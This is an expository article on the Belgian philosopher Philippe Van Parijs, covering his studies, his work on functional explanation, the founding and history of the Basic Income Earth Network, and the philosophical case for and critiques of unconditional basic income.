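# Philippe Van Parijs: education, career and work on basic income

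## Studies in Brussels, Louvain, Oxford, Bielefeld and Berkeley

Philippe Van Parijs, born in Brussels in 1951, is a Belgian political philosopher and professor emeritus at UCLouvain, the French-speaking Catholic University of Louvain in Louvain-la-Neuve. He is best known for defending basic income, a regular cash income paid to every member of a community individually, with no means test or work requirement. A means-tested minimum income, by contrast, goes only to people whose other income falls below a threshold, and, as Del Bò notes in *Philippe Van Parijs* (2024), such support commonly ends when they find a job or turn one down. Van Parijs came to the subject indirectly, after early work in the philosophy of science, and his first book dealt with how social scientists explain things.

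In his interview with Chesta, *For a Responsible Inexpertise* (2025), Van Parijs recalls that his childhood interest in history turned into an interest in politics, so he planned to study law. At sixteen he decided that he should first get clearer about the meaning of life by studying philosophy. At Saint-Louis, a university in Brussels that has since become part of UCLouvain, he ended up taking three first degrees at once, in philosophy, in law, and in economic, social and political sciences.

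Van Parijs already knew Saint-Louis from the public philosophy lectures he had attended there while still at secondary school. In *Jean Ladrière comme source d'inspiration* (2020), he writes that he sometimes understood neither the lecture nor the discussion until a small man in the front row summed up what everyone had said and asked a modest question. The man was Jean Ladrière, a Louvain professor trained in both mathematics and philosophy. According to UCLouvain's *Hommage au Pr Jean Ladrière*, his lectures introduced Wittgenstein and Popper to Louvain, and his Friday seminars covered catastrophe theory, the theory of evolution, the theory of justice and contemporary Marxism. Van Parijs later used or wrote about all four.

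When he moved to Louvain in 1971, Van Parijs hesitated between economics and philosophy, and he chose philosophy largely because of Ladrière. He proposed a thesis on Gaston Bachelard, then the most admired philosopher of science in the French-speaking world and widely seen as a mentor to Louis Althusser and Michel Foucault. Ladrière thought Bachelard interesting but not very rigorous, and suggested Karl Popper's *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* instead. Van Parijs remembers his reaction on reading it as "Finally a philosopher who writes clearly!" He says this exchange converted him to analytical philosophy, the mainly English-language style that emphasizes explicit definitions and step-by-step argument. He wrote two master's theses under Ladrière. One of the degrees was formally in sociology, a label loose enough to let him read sociobiology, historical linguistics and game theory.

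In 1974 he moved to Oxford "as a sort of intellectual refugee". The FNRS, Belgium's national fund for scientific research, funded the move with a research post and, according to UCLouvain, employed him until 1991. He worked on two doctorates at the same time, one in sociology at Louvain and one in philosophy at Oxford. Ladrière supervised the Louvain thesis and read the Oxford one chapter by chapter. Louvain awarded him his doctorate in 1977 and Oxford in 1980. Between the two, he studied a good deal of neoclassical, Marxian and Keynesian economics.

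He also spent a semester in Bielefeld and a period at Berkeley, and returned from Berkeley to Oxford in 1978. He said in Van Parijs and Chesta that his main achievement in Bielefeld was reading the whole first volume of *Capital* in German. He considered himself a man of the left and thought he ought to have read Marx.

### Explaining a practice by its effects

The Oxford thesis became *Evolutionary Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1981), which addresses an old problem. Social scientists often explain a practice by the good it does. *Functional explanation and evolutionary social science* gives two standard cases, Durkheim's claim that the division of labour exists in order to promote social solidarity and Marx's view that the state served the interests of the ruling class. Marx's case is easy to understand if the ruling class designed the state for that purpose. But such explanations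 usually involve effects that nobody intended and hardly anybody noticed. It is then hard to see how an effect could account for the practice that produces it, since the practice comes first.

Van Parijs removes the difficulty about time by explaining a ritual through a standing fact about the society, that its members would feel more attached to one another if they held the ritual. That fact can be true before anyone has held the ritual, just as a glass is fragile before it breaks. This is not enough, because a pendulum pushed to one side also returns to the position that restores equilibrium, and no one would call that the pendulum's function. So he adds that the effects must be good by some standard and that the practice must persist because they are good. He also requires anyone who offers such an explanation to identify the mechanism that connects the good effect to the survival of the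 practice.

Van Parijs accepts two mechanisms, natural selection and reinforcement. In a market, firms behave differently and those whose behaviour loses money go under, so profitable behaviour eventually prevails even if no manager understood why it was profitable. He takes reinforcement from behaviourist psychology, where an animal repeats what has brought it satisfaction. *El marxismo funcionalista rehabilitado* (Van Parijs, 1986), the Spanish translation of a 1982 reply to the Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster, distinguishes the two. Natural selection favours a feature by favouring the entity that has it, while under reinforcement the entity survives and changes its habits. A failing firm, for example, can try another way of setting prices instead of closing.

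Reinforcement selects practices for the satisfaction they bring, while natural selection selects only for survival or reproduction. Reinforcement can also explain a change within one society, while natural selection explains shifts in a whole population of societies. A plant can evolve without any awareness, but people will keep a practice for its effects only if some of them, some of the time, are at least vaguely aware of the connection. Van Parijs thought that natural selection covered few cases in the social sciences and that reinforcement was by far the more important mechanism. Language was his model case. Each speaker tries out variants and keeps what works, and together these small trials reshape the language without anyone having planned the result.

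Verdon (1985), in *Midwife or Toad?*, quotes and attacks one of the book's examples, which concerns marriage. In a society with about as many men as women, if some men have several wives, others will have none, so a given person's risk of frustration is lowest under monogamy. Van Parijs plots the possible marriage customs against people's chances of satisfaction, and monogamy is at the peak of the curve. People drop arrangements that frustrate them and keep those that don't, so the society settles at the peak. With a different ratio of men to women, the peak would be elsewhere. For cases with more than one peak, he used catastrophe theory, the branch of mathematics that describes how a gradual change in conditions can cause a sudden jump.

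Verdon, an anthropologist in Montreal, thought the example was wrong because polygyny can flourish where the sexes are equal in number, provided that men marry later than women and widows have to remarry. Anthropologists such as Jack Goody had traced it to production, political control and inheritance. Verdon also called the general argument circular, since Van Parijs defines functional explanations as those in which a practice exists because its effects are good, and then presents it as a discovery that people keep what satisfies them. Finally, he complained that the mechanism adds nothing to an explanation. Saying that a religious ritual maximises the participants' chances of satisfaction, for example, does not change Durkheim's theory of ritual. If a custom fails to match the prediction, one can always say that some other condition was at work or that two customs were both locally the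 best.

The charge of circularity is the weakest of these. A practice may do good without anyone noticing, or without anyone having tried an alternative. Reinforcement cannot explain why such a practice exists, so the mechanism excludes some cases and is not empty. Verdon's objection to the marriage example is stronger, because the example relies on a curve of satisfaction where it should have evidence of actual trials.

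### The September Group

Marxists relied on such explanations more heavily than most, and Marx was the subject on which Van Parijs found his closest intellectual company. In 1978, shortly after returning from Berkeley, he attended an Oxford seminar that the philosophers G. A. Cohen and Charles Taylor gave on Cohen's forthcoming *Karl Marx's Theory of History*. The book argues that a society has its particular relations of production (who owns and controls what) because they suit the development of its productive forces (tools, skills, knowledge). This explains the relations by their effects, and Cohen and Van Parijs were amazed to find that they had separately arrived at very similar analyses of how such explanations work. Cohen and Taylor asked Van Parijs to introduce the final session. Cohen was later the external examiner for his Oxford thesis, and they remained close friends until Cohen's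 death.

Van Parijs and Cohen disagreed on one point, whether a functional explanation could be justified before anyone had found its mechanism. Cohen held that good evidence could be enough. Van Parijs thought that disciplines without experiments could never supply such evidence, so he sided with Elster, who demanded the mechanism first.

He met the other two founders of the group through academic journals. The American economist John Roemer refereed one of his technical articles for the *Review of Radical Political Economics*, and an editor asked Van Parijs to review two of Elster's books. In September 1981 Cohen, Roemer and Elster invited him to a meeting in the philosophy department of University College London, along with the sociologist Erik Olin Wright and the political theorist Robert van der Veen. They called themselves the "No Bullshit Marxist Group". Van Parijs found the name arrogant,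 and one year, when it was his turn to convene the meeting, he proposed "September Group" instead. The group kept that name and still meets, though its surviving older members handed over the running of it in 2021.

In Van Parijs and Chesta, he describes its members as united by a commitment to social justice that drew on Marx and other parts of the left, and by their willingness to use "bourgeois" tools such as game theory, mathematical economics and analytical philosophy without apology. The movement that grew up around them became known as analytical Marxism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analytical Marxism* names Cohen, Elster and Roemer as its founders.

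Van Parijs never accepted the label "Marxist", although interviewers have continued to apply it. Misseri, in *En el siglo XLV se preguntarán qué hicimos en este período*, introduces him as an exponent of analytical Marxism. The label describes his associates and methods well enough, but it is misleading about his allegiance. He thinks Marx had many insights worth recycling, but he has always felt closer to John Stuart Mill in both temperament and doctrine, and he values Mill as a pioneer of both liberalism and socialism, as well as of feminism and ecology.

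Elster left after about ten years because he thought the group spent too much time on utopias. He wrote in his letter of resignation that he preferred to spend his summers reading Montaigne. Basic income was a typical example of the utopias he objected to. The members began to discuss it when van der Veen and Van Parijs brought them a draft of "A Capitalist Road to Communism". Wright then developed a programme of "real utopias", detailed designs for institutions that do not yet exist.

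### Rawls, found in 1974 and read later

*A Theory of Justice* (1971), by the American philosopher John Rawls, would do more than any other book to shape the case for basic income. Van Parijs noticed the new paperback in a bookshop in 1974, during his first weeks in Oxford, but did not recognise Rawls's name. He put the book aside for his two doctorates and his economics, and read it only in the 1980s, after returning to Belgium.

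Rawls holds that a society should distribute equally the means that people need for almost any plan of life, such as income and wealth, unless an unequal distribution benefits those who have least. On this view, the better of two economic systems is the one in which the worst-off fare better, even if it is more unequal.

Van Parijs put Rawls's difference principle to an unusual use in his 1982 reply to Elster. Elster had argued that functional explanation has no place in the social sciences and that Marxists should give it up. Van Parijs answered that reinforcement could justify it in general, but he found two serious obstacles in the Marxist case. The first is that a whole society rarely changes its economic system, whereas speakers of a language make countless small experiments. With so few trials, one can expect at most that systems which keep producing crises will not last, not that the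 best one will prevail. The second is conflict, because the ruling class stands to lose from a change of system even in the long run. The change may therefore not happen even though most people would gain from it.

He addressed the second obstacle by bringing in people's sense of injustice. If people come to regard an economic system as unjust once the worst-off would do better under another, such a system loses its legitimacy, the exploited fight harder, and the exploiters defend it half-heartedly. This argument uses Rawls's principle as a rough hypothesis about what makes people rebel. The hypothesis is fragile because it requires values to have some independence from class interests. Van Parijs conceded that the conditions for a sound functional Marxism were worryingly strict, and he advised Marxist theorists to put their effort elsewhere, for example into game theory.

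He himself concentrated on whether the principle was right. He was already writing a book about English-language theories of justice, and in 1984 he and Ladrière edited the first French book on Rawls. He collected most of the essays he wrote next in *Qu'est-ce qu'une société juste?* (1991) and *Marxism Recycled* (1993), and later described both books as preparation for *Real Freedom for All* (1995).

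## The Collectif Charles Fourier and the founding of the Basic Income Earth Network

The idea that Van Parijs later defended in those books came to him in December 1982, as an answer to unemployment. In a paper he circulated that month, he called it *allocation universelle*, roughly "universal allowance". In a 2022 newspaper column, which appears on the Freiburg Institute of Basic Income Studies (FRIBIS) page *Now on YouTube*, he describes it as a clever way to tackle "structural unemployment without relying on endless growth".

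He had given a fuller account in 1994, in Van Parijs and Genet's *Basisinkomen en volledige tewerkstelling*. Western Europe, unlike the United States, had many people who wanted work but stayed unemployed even when the economy picked up. Van Parijs did not think growth would solve this, because it runs into ecological limits and brings productivity gains that let firms produce more without hiring. Training helps the person who gets it but does little for total unemployment, just as one person sees better by standing up but nobody does if the whole audience stands. A compulsory shorter working week would hurt the low-skilled most. If their yearly pay stayed the same, each hour would cost employers more, and if their pay fell in proportion to their hours, it might drop below the guaranteed minimum income. A basic income would let people with jobs cut their hours voluntarily, and people without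 jobs could take part-time or badly paid work and still receive the basic income.

Van Parijs knew that others could reach the same proposal from different starting points. In the same text he mentions the neoliberal project of shrinking the welfare state and the post-Marxist hope of a capitalist road to communism. He shared the second with Robert van der Veen, his colleague in the September Group. BIEN (2026) summarises it as a tax-financed basic income that rises within welfare capitalism until the line between paid work and free time blurs. Basic income was therefore also an alternative for the left that did not depend on public ownership or full-time jobs for everyone.

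Van Parijs assumed that someone must have had such a clever idea before him, and he asked colleagues for tips. A friend at the OECD sent him a 1979 working paper from the University of Aston in England, "Can a social wage solve unemployment?". He wrote to the author, Stephen Cook, but the letter came back because Cook had just died, and the paper contained no references. Later tips led him to a Dutch trade union leader, a Swedish aristocrat living on Capri and the editor of a French magazine that had defended a "social income" since the 1930s.

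Nothing in Van Parijs's recollections suggests that he knew in 1982 of Joseph Charlier, who had published a plan for a national basic income in Brussels in 1848. According to BIEN's *A short history of the Basic Income idea*, Charlier wanted to pay every citizen a quarterly sum out of the rental value of all real estate, enough to "secure bread to all but truffles to no one". He expected this to make workers choosier, so that unpleasant industries would have to pay more. Erreygers (2017), in *Was Basic Income Invented in Belgium in 1848?*, describes a second Brussels proposal from the same year, short, anonymous and in Dutch, with no apparent link to Charlier's. Both proposals were nearly forgotten, and Van Parijs seems to have arrived at the idea independently.

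### The Collectif and its scenario

Van Parijs writes in his history of the network for BIEN that he formed a working group in the autumn of 1983 with two other young Louvain researchers, Paul-Marie Boulanger from demography and the economist Philippe Defeyt. UCLouvain's *Allocation universelle* dates the first discussions to 1982 and describes a small group of academics and trade unionists that the three coordinated. They signed their work "Collectif Charles Fourier", after the French utopian socialist. Fourier's own proposal only loosely resembled a basic income. He wanted an abundant minimum with no obligation to work, but provided in kind, including three modest meals a day, and most of what he wrote suggests that he meant it for the poor.

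The group entered an essay competition on the future of work run by the King Baudouin Foundation in Brussels. Its entry looks back from an imagined future in which the *allocation universelle* already exists and is as irreversible as universal suffrage. Loriaux and Loriaux (2016), writing as sceptics, describe the scenario in *L'allocation universelle*. Each person would automatically receive an individual payment meant to cover basic needs such as food, clothing and shelter.

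The country would make the change gradually, first unifying its pension schemes and its family allowances, bringing them into line with unemployment benefit, and merging them all into a much higher *minimex*, Belgium's means-tested minimum income. It would then make the payment unconditional while progressively deregulating the labour market. The Collectif expected the result to cost society less than the existing system, partly because the state would no longer need unemployment sign-on offices, separate pension and family allowance funds, or inquiries into people's entitlements.

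In its section headings, the Collectif promised the defeat of poverty, the abolition of unemployment and far fewer thankless jobs. Its reasoning about jobs resembled Charlier's. Once nobody had to work to survive, employers would have to automate unpleasant tasks, make them more bearable or pay more for them. Artistic and social work could attract people at lower pay because their basic needs would already be covered. Loriaux and Loriaux remark that unemployment disappears in this scenario because nobody counts or compensates it any more. That is a fair criticism of the slogan, but it overlooks that unemployed people who took paid work would keep their basic income, whereas under the existing rules they lost their benefit.

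The scenario also assumed that productivity would rise enough to cause massive technological unemployment while the average standard of living stayed comfortable, and that growth would face physical and human limits that made it absurd to rely on a recovery to re-employ everyone.

Ten years later, Van Parijs and Genet calculated figures for a much more cautious version, in which every resident aged 18 or over would receive 8,000 Belgian francs a month. Pensions and other benefits above that amount would continue, reduced by 8,000 francs, and smaller ones would end. Taxes on earnings would rise by 8,000 francs on average and the net minimum wage would fall by the same amount, so the state would roughly break even and household incomes would hardly change.

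The plan would change the incentive to take a job. A couple on the minimum income received 26,000 francs, so a job that paid less was not worth taking. Under the plan, 16,000 of the 26,000 would be theirs unconditionally, so a job paying more than 10,000 francs net would leave them better off. This version was far less radical than the one in the essay, since it kept most of the existing social security system in addition to the new payment.

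The Collectif won its prize in November 1984, and the Foundation published the group's text with four other winning scenarios. Michel Loriaux, who worked with Boulanger at Louvain's institute of demography, remembers Boulanger telling him that the Foundation did not want to take the research further. Loriaux guesses that it feared how the trade unions would react.

In April 1985 the Brussels monthly *La Revue nouvelle* devoted a whole 128-page issue to basic income (Van Parijs, Boulanger and Defeyt, *L'allocation universelle*, 1985). About ten invited authors responded, and according to Loriaux and Loriaux none of them was firmly in favour. Pierre Reman, an economist in the research department of the Christian trade union confederation, warned that such utopias could quickly turn into a suicide operation. The socialists did not reply to the invitation.

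The social philosopher André Gorz argued that the right could easily use the Collectif's solution to make unemployment and exclusion permanent. Gorz came to support an income independent of employment, which Loriaux and Loriaux, following the sociologist Mateo Alaluf, attribute to a loss of faith in work as a route to emancipation. But one of the books they cite for his support appeared in 1983, two years before his criticism, so the dates fit this explanation poorly. The title of his article distinguishes a right-wing version of the allowance from a left-wing one, which suggests that he objected less to the principle than to what governments of the time would do with it.

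### The conference of September 1986

The Collectif spent the prize money on a meeting. Van Parijs wrote personally to the people he had found, and sixty of them, most of whom had not known of one another, came to Louvain-la-Neuve on 4–6 September 1986. They included the German sociologist Claus Offe, the British economist Guy Standing of the International Labour Organisation, Greetje Lubbi from the Netherlands, and van der Veen.

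They came from different political traditions and had different concerns, including poverty, bureaucracy, feminism and the future of the welfare state. They agreed on the principle of a basic income but not on questions such as how high the payment should be and what should happen to existing benefits, which BIEN's members were still debating thirty years later.

At the final session several participants asked for a permanent association with a newsletter and regular conferences. Standing proposed the name Basic Income European Network (BIEN), which won easily because its acronym means "good" in French and Spanish. Under its 1988 statutes, BIEN's purpose was to link people interested in basic income and foster "informed discussion on this topic throughout Europe". The statutes did not require members to campaign for basic income. Peter Ashby, from a British federation of voluntary organisations,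 initially co-chaired the network with Offe and Standing.

Van Parijs edited the newsletter and later also became secretary. From 1988 to July 2001 the network printed 36 issues, three a year, in English only, though he tried to keep up with writing in other languages. The work was largely stapling, stuffing envelopes and sticking on stamps. Members often posted their fees in cash, because bank charges between European countries were prohibitive before the euro. From 1991 the Hoover Chair, his research centre at Louvain, served as BIEN's headquarters. *We Already Have a Solution for the Robot Apocalypse* (Mother Jones, 2017) reports that he could still see from his office window the mailbox where he had posted the first invitations, and quotes him as saying, "I'm quite amazed by the seed we threw on the ground now."

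The network met every two years, in Antwerp, Florence, Paris, London, Vienna, Amsterdam, Berlin and Geneva. Participants who wanted to share their papers usually had to print copies themselves and bring them in a suitcase. The network was small and easy to overlook. The American philosopher Karl Widerquist, who later co-chaired BIEN, already supported basic income in those years but had never heard of it.

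### From a European network to a worldwide one

By 2004 a quarter of BIEN's life members lived outside Europe, and some had been pressing for a global network for years. Van Parijs opposed the idea because he found it hard enough to run the network in Europe and thought a basic income made sense only in countries with a developed welfare state. A South African colleague told him he was as arrogant as Marx, who had expected socialism to come first in industrialised Western Europe.

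The internet removed the practical objection to BIEN going global, and the Brazilian politician Eduardo Suplicy did most to remove the other objection. Van Parijs tells the story in *The force of perseverance*. He met Suplicy, then a senator, in Rio de Janeiro in July 1994 and invited him to that year's congress in London. Suplicy became convinced, began lobbying for BIEN to go global, and in 2003 got both houses of Brazil's parliament to approve a "citizenship basic income" for all Brazilians, to be introduced gradually. Van Parijs attended the signing in Brasilia on 8 January 2004 and "returned home converted". On 20 September, at the Barcelona congress, the general assembly changed "European" to "Earth" in the network's name, keeping the acronym.

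The law was weaker evidence than it must have seemed at the ceremony. Under the heading of gradual implementation, Brazil mainly built the Bolsa Família, a benefit for poor families that requires their children to attend school. It has reduced extreme poverty, but it is not a basic income because it is means-tested and conditional. In August 2025 Suplicy, aged 84, was still campaigning for a basic income and addressed BIEN's congress near Rio from a hospital bed.

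BIEN's administration did not keep up with its growth. In June 2016, 23.1 percent of voters in a Swiss national referendum supported a basic income. That year, BIEN invited the British researcher Malcolm Torry onto its executive committee. Prochazka (2026), in *How basic income became impossible to ignore*, reports that Torry found the bank had closed BIEN's account, nobody was properly administering its Belgian registration, and Belgium had fined it for breaking tax law. Torry at first refused, then became unpaid general manager and moved BIEN to Britain, where it has been a registered charity since February 2018.

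BIEN's 2016 congress in Seoul tightened the definition of basic income by specifying that it is paid periodically and in cash. Some participants wanted to include a minimum level, so that governments could not pass off a token payment as a basic income. Others feared that this would exclude partial schemes that might grow, and the congress adopted the definition without an amount. In a separate resolution, a majority supported a payment high enough, together with social services, to help eliminate material poverty. The majority also opposed replacing services or benefits where this would leave vulnerable people worse off. That condition would have applied to the Collectif's plan to merge pensions, family allowances and unemployment benefit into one payment.

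Since the Seoul congress, BIEN has held congresses roughly every year, apart from a gap during the pandemic, and by 2022 it had affiliates in 30 countries. BIEN announced that the organisers had moved the 2026 congress from the University of Pennsylvania to Toronto because of political circumstances in the United States and uncertainty over visas. It took place at Toronto Metropolitan University on 20–22 August, in the network's fortieth year. Mureithi (2026), in *BIEN Congress 2026 Reflections*, reports over 120 presentations and participants from 25 countries. The hosts concluded that basic income works best alongside public services and social programmes, not as a standalone fix.

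### *Welfare for Markets*

Anton Jäger and Daniel Zamora Vargas give a less flattering explanation of the movement's success in *Welfare for Markets: A Global History of Basic Income* (2023), where they describe basic income as "welfare without the welfare state". They had already set out this thesis in *Historicizing Basic Income* (Zamora and Jäger 2019), which denies that basic income is a spontaneous or common-sense response to poverty. They argue that thinking about the social question had changed profoundly since the late nineteenth century, and that by the mid-1960s cash transfers and the price system had become the main tools of redistribution, at the expense of collective provision. Under collective provision, the state decides what people need and supplies it, for example by building housing or running clinics, whereas cash transfers leave people to buy it themselves. *Why These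 Leftists Oppose Free Money*, an interview with the two in The Nation, lists some of the people in their history, from the free-market economist Milton Friedman to Michel Foucault.

Many of the people at the 1986 meeting had hit on the same idea without knowing each other, and Van Parijs took this as a sign that it was a good one. Jäger and Zamora Vargas's thesis suggests instead that they hit on it because they had all absorbed the same change in thinking about markets. The Collectif's scenario gives this thesis some support, since it combined cash payments with deregulation and relied on employers' pursuit of profit to improve bad jobs, and Gorz had seen the danger at the time.

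Charlier is harder to fit into their account, because he proposed a national basic income in 1848, before the shift they describe. They can reply that almost nobody took up his proposal, and that the task is to explain why the idea caught on when it did. Van Parijs, in a column written a year before their book, attributed this to perseverance and technology, above all a long line of volunteers and cheap email. That explains how a small network survived, but not why governments and the public became receptive.

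More seriously, they do too little to distinguish between proposals that would have very different effects. Friedman wanted a cash payment to replace much of the welfare state. Van Parijs's 1994 plan kept pensions and unemployment benefits on top of the basic income, and BIEN passed a resolution in 2016 opposing cuts that would hurt the vulnerable. Their criticism therefore applies more strongly to the Collectif's 1984 essay than to Van Parijs's later plan.

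## The books that argue for basic income

Van Parijs addressed his first long argument for basic income to Marxists. In May 1983 he wrote a draft called "The Capitalist Transition to Communism", which the September Group discussed in London that autumn. Robert van der Veen, who had a formal model of how a socialist society could become a communist one, helped him expand it. *Theory and Society* published their article, *A Capitalist Road to Communism*, in 1986, with comments from six critics and a reply.

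In Marx's terms, workers under socialism own the means of production together and share the product according to the work each has done. Under communism, society meets everyone's basic needs, and what people receive does not depend on how much they work. Marxists valued socialism as the way to communism. Van der Veen and Van Parijs proposed a way through capitalism instead, since its definition allows a state to pay people who contribute nothing to production.

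They thought that only an unconditional grant would lead there. Unemployment benefit is an indirect wage, because claimants must be unable to find work. A means-tested minimum income cuts the link with work, but each increase would make more low-paid jobs not worth taking. As productivity grew, the state could keep raising the unconditional grant to the highest level the economy could sustain, until it made up most of people's income. Wages would then be little more than pocket money, and people would mostly do work they found worth doing.

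Elster (1986), in *Comment on van der Veen and Van Parijs*, objected that social scientists can estimate only the short-term, partial or local effects of a reform, so no majority would support one for the sake of its long-term effects on society as a whole. Elster also thought it unfair "for able-bodied people to live off the labor of others", and that workers would correctly see the grant as "a recipe for exploitation of the industrious by the lazy".

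After the joint reply, "Universal Grants Versus Socialism", each author developed his own answer. According to the summary in *Basic Income*, an anthology of the debate (Widerquist, Noguera and colleagues, 2013), van der Veen argued in 1991 that people resent idlers largely because they imagine everyone doing the same, but that a grant at a sustainable level would not tempt most people to stop working. He added that many of those living on it would be looking for a suitable job. Van Parijs's own answer was that idlers would be living off their own share of wealth that workers had no special claim to.

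Elster's point about prediction has held up better. Van der Veen and Groot (2024), in *Revisiting the capitalist road to communism*, modelled a grant that rises with labour-saving technology. Their baseline simulation shows that the economy could reach communism before machines had replaced all labour. But the versions they consider politically viable, and only "to some extent", include market socialist reforms. The original article, which van der Veen co-wrote, had proposed skipping socialism.

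### *Real Freedom for All*

In *Real Freedom for All* (1995), Van Parijs started from freedom, the value that defenders of the free market usually claim as theirs. On his account, a free society meets three conditions:

1. Security: it has a well-enforced system of rights.
2. Self-ownership: under that system each person owns herself, which rules out slavery and forced labour.
3. Leximin opportunity: people with the fewest opportunities to do whatever they might want to do have as many as possible, then the next fewest, and so on.

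Where the conditions conflict, the earlier ones normally take priority, though a small breach of one may be acceptable for a large gain in another.

Many libertarians would stop after the first two. Van Parijs calls his own position "real libertarianism", because someone who has the right to take a training course but cannot afford it is only formally free to take it. He measures this freedom by people's means, not their satisfaction. *Justifying Basic Income* (1996), a review of the book, agrees with him that equalising satisfaction would be unjust, since people with expensive tastes would get more than people who had learned to live on little.

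Van Parijs wants the basic income paid in cash so that people can decide for themselves what to do with their share. He opposes a work requirement because it would reserve the payment for people whose idea of a good life includes a job, and he thinks a just state should not favour one idea of the good life over another. Under the leximin rule, the grant should be as high as possible, because people with no other income have only the grant. Beyond a certain point, however, higher taxes discourage so much work, saving and training that they bring in less money, so Van Parijs wants the tax rates that can pay for the largest grant year after year.

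An equal grant would still leave a disabled person with fewer opportunities than others, so Van Parijs would fund compensation first and pay the basic income out of what remains. His test for who is owed compensation, which he calls "undominated diversity", compares everything each person has, including talents and physical capacities as well as money. If everyone in the society, whatever their idea of a good life, would rather have Anna's whole set than Bruno's, then society owes Bruno compensation until at least one person would prefer his. The test's weakness is that compensation can stop too early, since a single person with unusual but genuine preferences is enough to end Bruno's claim.

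Van Parijs compared the best versions of capitalism and socialism by asking which could durably give more real freedom to those who have least. Socialism might avoid some of the waste of competition and unemployment, and a state that owns the capital has less reason to fear that it will move abroad. But capitalism forces firms to innovate, and he tentatively concluded that this gives it the advantage, provided that it pays the highest sustainable basic income. No capitalist country does, so his defence of capitalism is also a criticism of all existing capitalist countries.

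### Jobs as shared assets

Van Parijs still had to show where the money would come from and why people were entitled to it. He had worked this out in *Why Surfers Should Be Fed* (Van Parijs, 1991) with two characters of equal talent, Crazy and Lazy. Crazy wants a high income and works hard, while Lazy prefers leisure. Each has a right to an equal plot of land. If Crazy wants to farm both plots, she can pay Lazy the market value of his, and that payment is his basic income. Van Parijs adapted the idea from the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined immigrants bidding for an island's resources with equal numbers of clamshells.

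In the 1995 book, Van Parijs expected that a basic income funded from land and inherited wealth in a modern economy would range from "the pathetically low to the frankly negligible". He put gifts and bequests at 10 to 15 percent of national income, and a tax on them would bring in less than that because people would save less.

Van Parijs identified jobs as a much larger asset. Economists had two explanations for why wages can stay above the level at which everyone who wanted a job would have one, even in a competitive market. One is that hiring, training and firing cost money, which gives existing staff bargaining power. The other is that better-paid staff work harder, because they have more to lose or because they feel well treated. Either way, an equally skilled unemployed person would do the job for less but cannot get it. Part of the wage, the employment rent, therefore comes from the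 luck of holding a scarce job. Van Parijs treats this rent like the value of scarce land, in which everyone has an equal share.

In an invented example, a society has 100 people and 80 jobs, each paying 2,000 euros a month. If wages fell until everyone who wanted such a job had one, each job would pay 1,500 euros. The employment rent is the difference, 500 euros per job, or 40,000 euros in all. If the state could tax away the whole rent and share it equally, each person would receive 400 euros. Workers would end up with 1,900 euros and people without jobs with 400.

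The example assumes that all jobs and workers are alike, that only pay makes a job attractive, and that someone knows the market-clearing wage. Nobody can observe that wage, and it would change once people had a basic income to fall back on. The state also could not collect the full 40,000 euros. If firms pay the extra 500 to motivate their staff, taxing all of it would lead them to raise wages or cut jobs.

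For these reasons Van Parijs settled for a cruder method, a tax on wages in general. He accepted that some people would lose their jobs because of the tax, as long as the grant rose. He also pointed out that employment rents can exist without unemployment, because many people in bad jobs would be able and willing to do better ones at the going wage.

A general wage tax also falls on people who do unpleasant jobs that carry little rent. Van der Veen and Groot would assess each type of job separately, in something like an auction. Van Parijs and Vanderborght (2019), in *Ethically Justifiable, Economically Sustainable, Politically Achievable?*, consider this needlessly complicated, because a basic income would itself push up the pay for unpleasant work.

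### The surfer

The hardest case for this theory is someone who could work but prefers not to. Van Parijs took his example from Hawaii, where a Senator Yee had wanted to deny public support to "welfare hippies", and from Rawls, who wrote about surfers in Malibu. Rawls's difference principle seemed to count full-time surfers among the worst-off, since they had almost no income. In 1988 Rawls suggested counting leisure as one of the goods a society distributes. People who do no work have eight more hours of it a day than people who work a standard day. He treated those hours as equal in value to everything the worst-off workers have, so the surfers "must find a way to support themselves".

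Van Parijs thought this rule was biased towards Crazy. If a windfall made society richer without anyone working harder, full-time workers could take all of it and Lazy would get nothing. Under his own rule, surfers give up their share of the available jobs and receive part of the rent in return, though they would still have to earn the money for fancy surfboards. He wrote that the people who take an unfair share of society's resources are "people like myself and most of my readers", who have attractive jobs.

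The political theorist Stuart White made the most careful case against this in 1997. He held that anyone who accepts a decent minimum from a cooperative economy, and is able to work, should do a decent minimum of work in return, though not necessarily put in as much as they take out. He then applied this principle to each source of the grant. Surfers may have their share of the value of land, because nobody made it, and of machines left by generations now dead. But jobs exist only where people cooperate, and they are valuable because they give access to what others produce. Sharing out job rents without asking for any work would therefore let surfers exploit workers. Without those rents, the grant would be too small to live on. Citizen's Income Trust, reviewing White's later book *The Civic Minimum*, reports the further point that somebody still has to do the work even if part of the wage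 is rent.

In 2000 *Boston Review* published an essay by Van Parijs with fifteen responses, which became the book *What's Wrong with a Free Lunch?* (2001). He began his reply by calling the comments "unexpectedly sympathetic", though not all were. William Galston objected on grounds of reciprocity. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson expected some young, healthy adults without families to give up work for "a life of idle fun", and thought this would undermine the sense of obligation behind the welfare state.

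Anderson also rejected Van Parijs's idea of freedom. In her view, people owe one another the particular freedoms they need to live as equals, so education matters more than the chance to surf. She added that the same amount of cash does less for a disabled person, or for someone looking after children, than for a healthy adult without dependents. Van Parijs had partly answered this in the 1995 book by proposing to compensate disabled people first, but that does little for carers.

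Van Parijs and Vanderborght allow the state to provide part of the basic income as education and health care. They ask people to imagine having nothing but the highest sustainable grant, without knowing their own characteristics, including their state of health, and to consider how much of it they would want as free or subsidised schooling and medical care. The authors claim only that this gives "rough guidelines".

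Their main reply on reciprocity distinguishes two kinds of justice. Cooperative justice applies to people who have joined a common project, such as preparing the daily family meal, and requires those who benefit to do their part. Distributive justice concerns what everyone is entitled to before any project begins, and aims at equal opportunity. They admit that the line between the two needs refining, since production for the market might also count as cooperation. This is a large concession because White's objection depends on that point.

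The Dutch philosopher Gijs van Donselaar raised a different objection by asking how Crazy and Lazy would fare without each other. Suppose there are four plots of land, and that Lazy would farm one if he were alone, while Crazy would farm three if she were. If each gets two plots and may rent them out, Lazy can charge Crazy for a plot he would never have used. Crazy is then worse off than she would be alone, and Lazy is better off. Van Donselaar calls this parasitism. A surfer who would turn down every job is in the same position as Lazy. Van Parijs can reply that people's shares should not depend on what they happen to want, but van Donselaar disputes this.

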